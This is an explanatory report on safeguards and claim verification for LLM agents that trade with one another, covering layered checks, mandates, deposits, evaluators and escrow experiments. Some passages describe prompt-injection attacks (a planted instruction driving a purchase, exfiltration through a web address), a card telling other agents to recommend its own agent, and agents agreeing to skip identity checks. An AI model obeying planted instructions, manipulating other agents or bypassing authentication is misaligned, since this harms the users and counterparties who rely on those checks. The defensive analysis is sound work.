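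Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, offer water and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods.

| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and the user's authority | Rejects a plan to enter during a rest period |
| Operational | Once sensors show the current situation | Whether the robot may act under these conditions | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
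| Functional | While the robot moves | Whether each movement is safe | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

For a payment, the equivalents might be comparing the purchase with the owner's instructions, checking the current price and balance, and confirming the amount and recipient as the bank sends the money.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design with fewer than three separate stages must either miss a check or contain the three stages internally. The second possibility weakens the claim, because a single program that made all three checks in turn would count as containing three stages. The practical advice is to check at all three times and make each check separately auditable.

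The argument also gives a minimum for the system's overall safety. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With the illustrative values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the minimum is 0.77. This does not require the layers to fail independently. A more precise figure requires knowing how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have. If the first layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third might succeed 94% and 96% of the time, which gives

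0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

If the layers were independent and filtering had no benefit, the result would be 0.787. Another exact formula in the paper gives 0.826 because it uses different guesses about how often layers fail together. Both formulas describe the same robot, so at least one set of guesses must be wrong. Even at 0.857, at least one guarantee would fail in about one run in seven.

It is hard to make up for a weak layer by improving the others. If the second layer's probability fell to 0.75, the minimum would fall to 0.62, and increasing the other two probabilities to 0.99 would raise the minimum only to 0.73.

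These bounds assume that the request comes from an authorised user and that each layer's guarantee supplies what the next layer assumes. Someone must also measure the probabilities, and remeasure them whenever the model changes. Standard statistical methods do not fit, because each of an agent's steps depends on the earlier ones. If the layers share an LLM, one fault may affect several of them. The most serious limit for an agent economy is that the design covers a single agent and does not check whether messages from other agents are honest.

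### Guarding a few actions

The main objection to a fail-safe default for LLM agents is that open-ended tasks have no fixed list of unsafe states. An intersection manager only has to prevent two cars from occupying the same tile, but an agent organising a conference could offend a speaker, reveal a guest's illness or book a hall without wheelchair access. Bensalem and colleagues agree that designers cannot enumerate an agent's possible failures.

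A protocol can still guard a short list of consequential actions, such as paying, deleting, publishing and granting access. For example, Railway now has a file-deletion command that blocks AI agents, so a human must run it. The agent may do everything else without a grant, and the protocol does not need to check whether the agent's overall plan is wise.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that such actions are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that would still be about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. The share could be much higher among agents that shop or negotiate.

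Guarding more actions means more interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs under a rule that requires approval for anything above their two lowest classes. This would have produced 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. People may not keep reading so many requests. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

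A short list can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of ordinary steps. An agent might read a private document and then open a web page whose address contains the document's contents, and both steps look like reading. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that guarded only changes would have caught 18 of them, while also guarding web requests made after the agent had read data would have caught all 29, with only nine more approval requests across the harmless runs. The recorded runs all came from one older model, and nobody tested what the agents would have done after a refusal.

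### What a coordinator costs

The budget example works because one coordinator sees every proposal, but waiting for that coordinator can cause delays. The coordinator can check a sum quickly, but when a decision needs a human, Sterling's proof assumes all other activity stops until the human decides. That is reasonable for one patient's treatment but not for a market with thousands of agents.

A coordinator can also fail. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of robots that all stood idle because their central planner misjudged their progress. In the message-fault experiment, agents that could all communicate directly still completed 53% of their tasks. Agents arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%, because they had no other path for the lost information.

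On the other hand, a coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models n agents that each make an error with probability p, and a coordinator that catches a share d of the errors. The chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If five agents each have a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one error goes uncaught is 41% with no checking and 12% if the coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, and they leave out the coordinator's own errors. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams without a coordinator also spent more effort on communication.

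Concentrated power is harder to measure. A coordinator that sees every proposal learns what each participant wants and how much it can spend, and it could favour its own customers. The FAA had a similar concern when a drone company hosted the server that authorised its competitors. The coordinator's power matters a great deal when participants are strangers, but little if they have the same owner, as both agents in the budget example might.

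Strangers could instead use a separate coordinator for each resource, much as each intersection has its own manager. The airline would grant seats, the hotel would grant rooms and the bank would control the account. A failure at the hotel would leave the airline running, and no company would see the whole trip. The agent would have to coordinate the bookings itself. For example, it could ask for a short hold on both a seat and a room, pay only once it had both, and otherwise let the holds expire. But free holds would tempt selfish agents to overbook, just as free cancellation does at an intersection.

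## How can the claims of AI agents be checked?

A coordinator can check a budget with one addition because it keeps the running total itself. Most of what one agent tells another is harder to verify, and the right check depends on the claim. For example, an agent that sells translations might claim that it belongs to a well-known agency, that it is authorized to sign contracts for that agency, that it can translate Japanese legal documents, that it will finish by Friday, and later that it has finished.

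| Claim | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | A signed credential | Whether the signer is honest |
| Whom it acts for | A mandate signed by the owner | Whether the owner would like the result |
| What it can do | Tests on sample tasks | Whether the same version does the real work |
| What it will do | A deposit, or payment held until delivery | Whether anyone can prove a breach |
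| What it has done | Inspection or measurement of the result | Depends on the task |

### Who the agent is

Under A2A, the protocol through which agents find one another, an agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that gives the agent's name, its skills and how to reach it. The card may carry a digital signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client checks the signature by putting the card into a standard form, fetching the signer's public key and using it to test the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of that key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The client still has to decide whether the key belongs to the organisation it expects, because an impostor can sign a card with its own key.

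Signing is also optional under the standard, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. A genuine signature confirms who wrote a card but does not show that its contents are true. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card carried a message to other agents that its own agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The reviewers judged only the cards' text and did not test the agents, so some of the benign cards may describe skills that the agents lack.

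Public A2A agents still seem rare, judging by the number of cards. Companies may use many more in private, since Albayaydh and Zhao count over 150 organisations that have adopted the protocol.

Some companies could not tell which of their own agents had acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% used shared keys, and the rest used human staff's credentials. If five agents share a key, a signature made with it could have come from any of them.

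Agents may also skip an available check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLM agents had credentials to identify themselves to each other but occasionally agreed not to use them. An ordinary program that rejects unauthenticated messages would remove that choice.

### Whom it acts for

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has allowed an agent to do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (AP2), a Google standard, defines two linked kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make a particular purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Users who are present see and approve the final basket, while those who are absent set limits in advance.

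Suppose Ana wants running shoes for at most $120 and will be offline when her agent finds them.

1. Ana approves the limits on a trusted screen, which must run ordinary code and not an LLM. The signed mandate includes her agent's public key and should expire soon.
2. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the merchant signs a record of the exact basket and price.
3. The agent signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them along with the relevant parts of Ana's.
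4. Ordinary programs at the merchant and the payment provider check the signatures, confirm that the mandates refer to that basket, and compare the purchase with Ana's limits.

If a planted instruction causes the agent to try to buy a $400 watch, the last step fails and Ana keeps her money, but every check passes if the instruction causes it to buy a poor pair of shoes for $119.

AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate of this kind until it receives a rejection of the previous one, to stop it from using Ana's approval for several purchases. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful payment provider would keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

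Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. Ana might give her travel agent $500, and that agent might let a second agent spend $200 of it on a hotel. The hotel would need to verify both steps and confirm that the second agent had no more authority than the first could give. Otsuka and colleagues report that OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single step well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, and MCP leaves identity to other standards.

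The companies that handle a payment don't routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to find this out.

### What it can do

Several proposals would attach signed credentials to an agent's skills. *InterSAGE* (2026) requires a credential for every skill or tool that an agent advertises, and concludes that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not have. For tools, though, the credential shows only that the provider has authorised the agent to use them, not that the agent can use them competently.

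*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) assigns each skill, a package of instructions or code that an agent can load, one of four verification levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. A human must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. At the declared level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within a stated list. The formal level requires a machine-checked proof that they do. Such a proof can show that a translation skill touches no forbidden files, but not that it translates well. The levels are fixed because an agent might argue for a higher rating on a sliding scale.

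An agent's claim to be competent has to be tested, much as drone service suppliers must pass automated tests before approval. If an agent fails a share p of tasks, its chance of passing n sample tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 6% of tasks has a 4.5% chance of passing 50 in a row. A perfect score on 50 tasks is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 6%, but not that the agent is 99% reliable. The sample tasks must also resemble the real work.

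An agent's owner could run the test on an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that special hardware can already tie test results to the model that answers customers, but a full guarantee would also have to cover the agent's tools and memory. A bank that accepts an agent's credentials should ask for separate evidence of the agent's performance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also distinguishes credentials from performance.

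### What it will do

No credential can settle what an agent will do next, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can respond differently to the same input. A buyer can instead make a broken promise expensive by requiring a deposit. If b is the deposit, q the chance that the buyer detects cheating and collects it, and g the gain from cheating, the deposit deters a selfish agent only if

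qb > g

Suppose the translation agent saves $50 by skipping a promised review, and the client would catch this 20% of the time. With a $200 deposit, the agent's expected loss is 0.2 × $200 = $40, so it still gains $10 on average by cheating. The deposit has to exceed $50/0.2 = $250 to make cheating unprofitable. If the client caught half of all cheating, anything over $100 would be enough.

The agent also needs a separate deposit for each job. If a single $300 deposit covers ten jobs, the agent can cheat on all of them, gain $500 and lose at most $300.

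Large deposits are hard on honest agents. If clients wrongly claim a $250 deposit on 5% of honest jobs, an honest agent loses an average of $12.50 per job, which may be more than its profit.

Buyers often rely on an evaluator, a person or program that decides whether the work is good enough. A dishonest seller might bribe the evaluators, so they may need deposits too. For a job that needs t approvals, Sun and colleagues show that each evaluator's deposit must satisfy

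b > g/(tq)

If a dishonest seller would gain $1,000, two evaluators must approve, and each false approval has a 20% chance of a penalty, each evaluator must deposit more than $1,000/(2 × 0.2) = $2,500. The two would deposit over $5,000 to protect a $1,000 job. The formula assumes that someone can later prove that an approval was false. If the quality of the work is a matter of taste, the chance of a penalty may be close to zero, and no realistic deposit will be large enough.

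### When a correct protocol pays for bad work

A deposit works only if somebody can tell whether the agent kept its promise. In a systematic review published in October 2026, Sun and colleagues examined whether existing systems can establish this. The review covers decentralised infrastructure, in which agents trade through shared protocols and no single platform controls the whole task. They assessed 12 systems and standards, including AP2, against 17 groups of requirements that follow a task from finding a seller to resolving disputes. None fully ensured that accepted work meets the task. Seven did so only under further assumptions, such as an honest evaluator, and five did not do so at all. AP2 is among the five because a mandate authorises payment but is not meant to assess the goods.

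They then ran 840 simulated tasks. In one design, an authorisation was enough to release the money, while the other was also meant to require an evaluator's approval. They introduced faults such as silent evaluators and malformed evidence. For tasks with a checkable answer, the agent had to sort a list. To check that the results did not depend on a particular list, the team repeated the tests with all 364 lists of up to five items made from −1, 0 and 1. The pattern was the same in all 11,648 additional runs.

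Another experiment used the unmodified code of ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The buyer's payment stays locked until an evaluator approves the work, and returns to the buyer if the evaluator doesn't approve it in time. The task was to compute a document's digital fingerprint, which a program can easily check.

| How the escrow learned whether the work was good | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
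|---|---|---|
| The evaluator decided | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checked the answer, but only the evaluator could start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the seller could also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The escrow followed its rules every time, but those rules required only the authorised evaluator's approval, so it paid for 12 wrong answers that the evaluator had approved. The researchers chose the faults, so the table shows what the protocol allows, not how often sellers get paid for bad work in practice.

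The second row shows that honest sellers need protection too. A program that never accepts bad work is of little use to a seller who can't get it to run. Technicalities can also hurt honest sellers. When eight LLMs computed fingerprints for eight documents each, all 64 results were correct, but nine answers were not in the required format.

### Guarantees that connect

Sun and colleagues propose a test called guarantee closure. For each promise that a task depends on, the designer asks where the system establishes it and whether every later step that relies on it actually uses it. In a sorting job, for example, the buyer and seller first agree that the result must be in order and contain exactly the original items. The checker must test both conditions, because an empty list counts as sorted even when items are missing. Before paying, the escrow must confirm that the checker's approval refers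 to this job, this result and these conditions.

The test distinguishes two kinds of failure. A hole is a guarantee that nobody provides, as when the only evaluator stops responding and a good seller has no other way to get paid. A break occurs when the evidence exists but a later step doesn't use it, as when a checker finds an error and the escrow still releases payment because it checks only for the buyer's authorisation. Drone planning has a similar weakness: a service supplier can hold a neighbour's flight plan, as the rules require, and still file a conflicting plan.

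Repairing a break requires connecting two steps, while repairing a hole requires a new mechanism, such as letting the seller start the checking program. In the simulations, making the payment step check the approval blocked the payments that lacked a matching approval. Letting the seller start the checking program rescued some good work after an evaluator went silent, but in five of eleven cases with a checkable answer, good work still ended up without a usable approval. Of the 68 guarantees that the tasks needed, 16 held throughout, 40 remained unproven and 12 had holes, mostly because payment could arrive too late. This standard is demanding, and a small purchase may not need to meet all of it.

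### Three evaluators or one?

When no program can check the work, a buyer might ask several evaluators and follow the majority. If three evaluators each err 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third evaluators add nothing. Real evaluators probably fall somewhere between. The middle column below assumes that they share one verdict half of the time and judge independently otherwise.

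| Evaluators | Independent errors | Half shared | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 10% |

In the middle column, the error never falls below 5%, no matter how many evaluators there are. LLM evaluators are likely to share errors because they may use the same model, prompt, tools or sources.

Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 of which fell below the chosen standard. They formed committees from the eight models they ran locally. The typical committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers, whether it had one, three, five or seven members. Shared errors are only part of the explanation. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, and a majority vote makes errors more likely when most members are usually wrong.

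The voting rule also mattered. When two of the stronger models both had to approve an answer, they let through 17 poor ones. Adding a third model lowered the number to 13 if all three had to approve, but raised it to 34 if two approvals were enough. Requiring unanimity also blocked more good answers. The human ratings measured helpfulness, which is a matter of judgement, so some disagreements between the models and the human raters may not be the models' mistakes.

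### Tasks with a meter and tasks without

A power meter records how much energy a plant delivers, whatever its owner claims. Primary radar, which detects echoes from an aircraft's body, can locate the aircraft even if its crew reports a false position. Both instruments can fail, and an attacker may tamper with a meter, but neither depends on what the measured party reports. An agent's message that it has finished a task is more like the crew's report than like a meter or radar reading.

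*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends checks that do not depend on the agent's own output, and notes that the system must then trust the checker. For some tasks, the check can be as reliable as a meter reading, but many others can be measured only in part.

| Task | What a buyer can measure | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | Its order and contents | Nothing |
| Pay an invoice | The bank's record of the payment | Whether the invoice was fair |
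| Book a hotel | The hotel's record of the booking | Whether the hotel suits the traveller |
| Write software | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Translate a contract | Whether every clause is there | Accuracy and tone |
| Write a research report | Whether the quotations match their sources | Whether the conclusions follow |
| Negotiate a price | The price paid | Whether a better price was available |

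The measurement of an agent's work should come from someone other than the seller. A hotel's own record is better evidence of a booking than a confirmation written by the agent. Buyers can also split a job, paying automatically for the part that can be measured and paying for the rest after a person has reviewed it. For a research report, a program could catch invented quotations before an expert spent time on the argument.

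The negotiated price is hard to check for another reason. An agent's claim to have saved its owner $40 depends on what the owner would have paid otherwise, which no instrument records. American Efficient made the same kind of claim when it sold other people's electricity savings.

### Registries and legal liability

If a buyer can't check an agent's work before paying, it helps to know who can be held responsible if the work is bad. *The Agent Economy* observes that nobody can meaningfully fine or imprison an agent. A person or company behind the agent can pay damages, and this is the main argument for a public registry of agents. The registry could link each agent to a legally responsible owner, list what the agent is allowed to do, and record whether any market has expelled it.

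Liability would give owners a reason to test their agents and limit what those agents can do, and it can make owners pay far more than a deposit would cover. But few people would sue over a $50 translation, an owner may be bankrupt by the time a court rules, and the buyer still has to prove that the work was bad.

Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Ordinary contract law presumably still applies to owners, but the protocols give courts little help. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, A2A does not cover the legal relationship between organisations. AP2's signed mandates and receipts could serve as evidence of what each side approved, but the standard does not specify how to resolve a dispute.

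Industry and governments are still working out how to check agents' claims. The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remains unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction. The trade body UK Finance has asked for clearer rules on digital verification, according to *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible demonstration project for the US standards agency NIST. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

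### Privacy, exclusion and cheap identities

A public registry could expose people as well as protect them. Anyone who linked an agent to its owner might learn what that person buys, which illnesses they ask about or which jobs they apply for. A business might not want rivals to see everything its agents can do. Selective disclosure reduces the problem by letting an agent prove one fact from a signed document without showing the rest. AP2 requires shopping agents to reveal only the parts of a mandate that the current purchase needs, and *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes a similar method for agent cards. But whoever checks a spending limit has to see it, so a seller that checks it learns how much more it could have charged. A registry could also keep owners' names secret and release them only to a court, though someone would have to guard the list.

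Identity checks also exclude people. *The Agent Economy* objects that banks ask for documents that no agent can obtain, and proposes that agents issue their own identities and use their reputations as collateral. It focuses on agents that act without a human sponsor, but the objection seems stronger for people who lack official documents and small developers who can't afford the paperwork. Requiring identification only for large payments would keep smaller trades open to them.

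Self-issued identities have the opposite problem, because anyone can create a new one in moments. An agent with a bad reputation can return under another name, and an owner can run many copies of the same model that rate one another highly. A reputation deters cheating only if it is worth more than the gain from cheating once and starting again under a new identity.

Existing public records do little to help buyers check agents' claims. Sun and colleagues examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents in ERC-8004, an identity registry on Ethereum. They found 980 feedback records, 645 of them from a single source. None of the 219 documents they could read contained a task identifier in the fields they searched. The registry can show who left feedback, but a buyer usually can't tell whether it refers to work the agent actually did.

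A market can make extra identities less useful by basing influence on deposits. Kleros, a system for settling disputes, selects jurors according to how much they have staked, so splitting the same money among a hundred names gives no advantage. However, this method gives more influence to people with more money. Limiting each person to one account avoids this problem, but *Toward Web 4.0* points out that such limits don't carry over easily to agents, since one person may legitimately run several.

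A market could also limit new agents to small jobs and raise the limit as they complete them. With a $20 limit, a dishonest agent could take only $20 before buyers noticed. An owner with a thousand new agents could still take $20,000 unless the limit applied to the owner. The market would then need to know who owned each agent.
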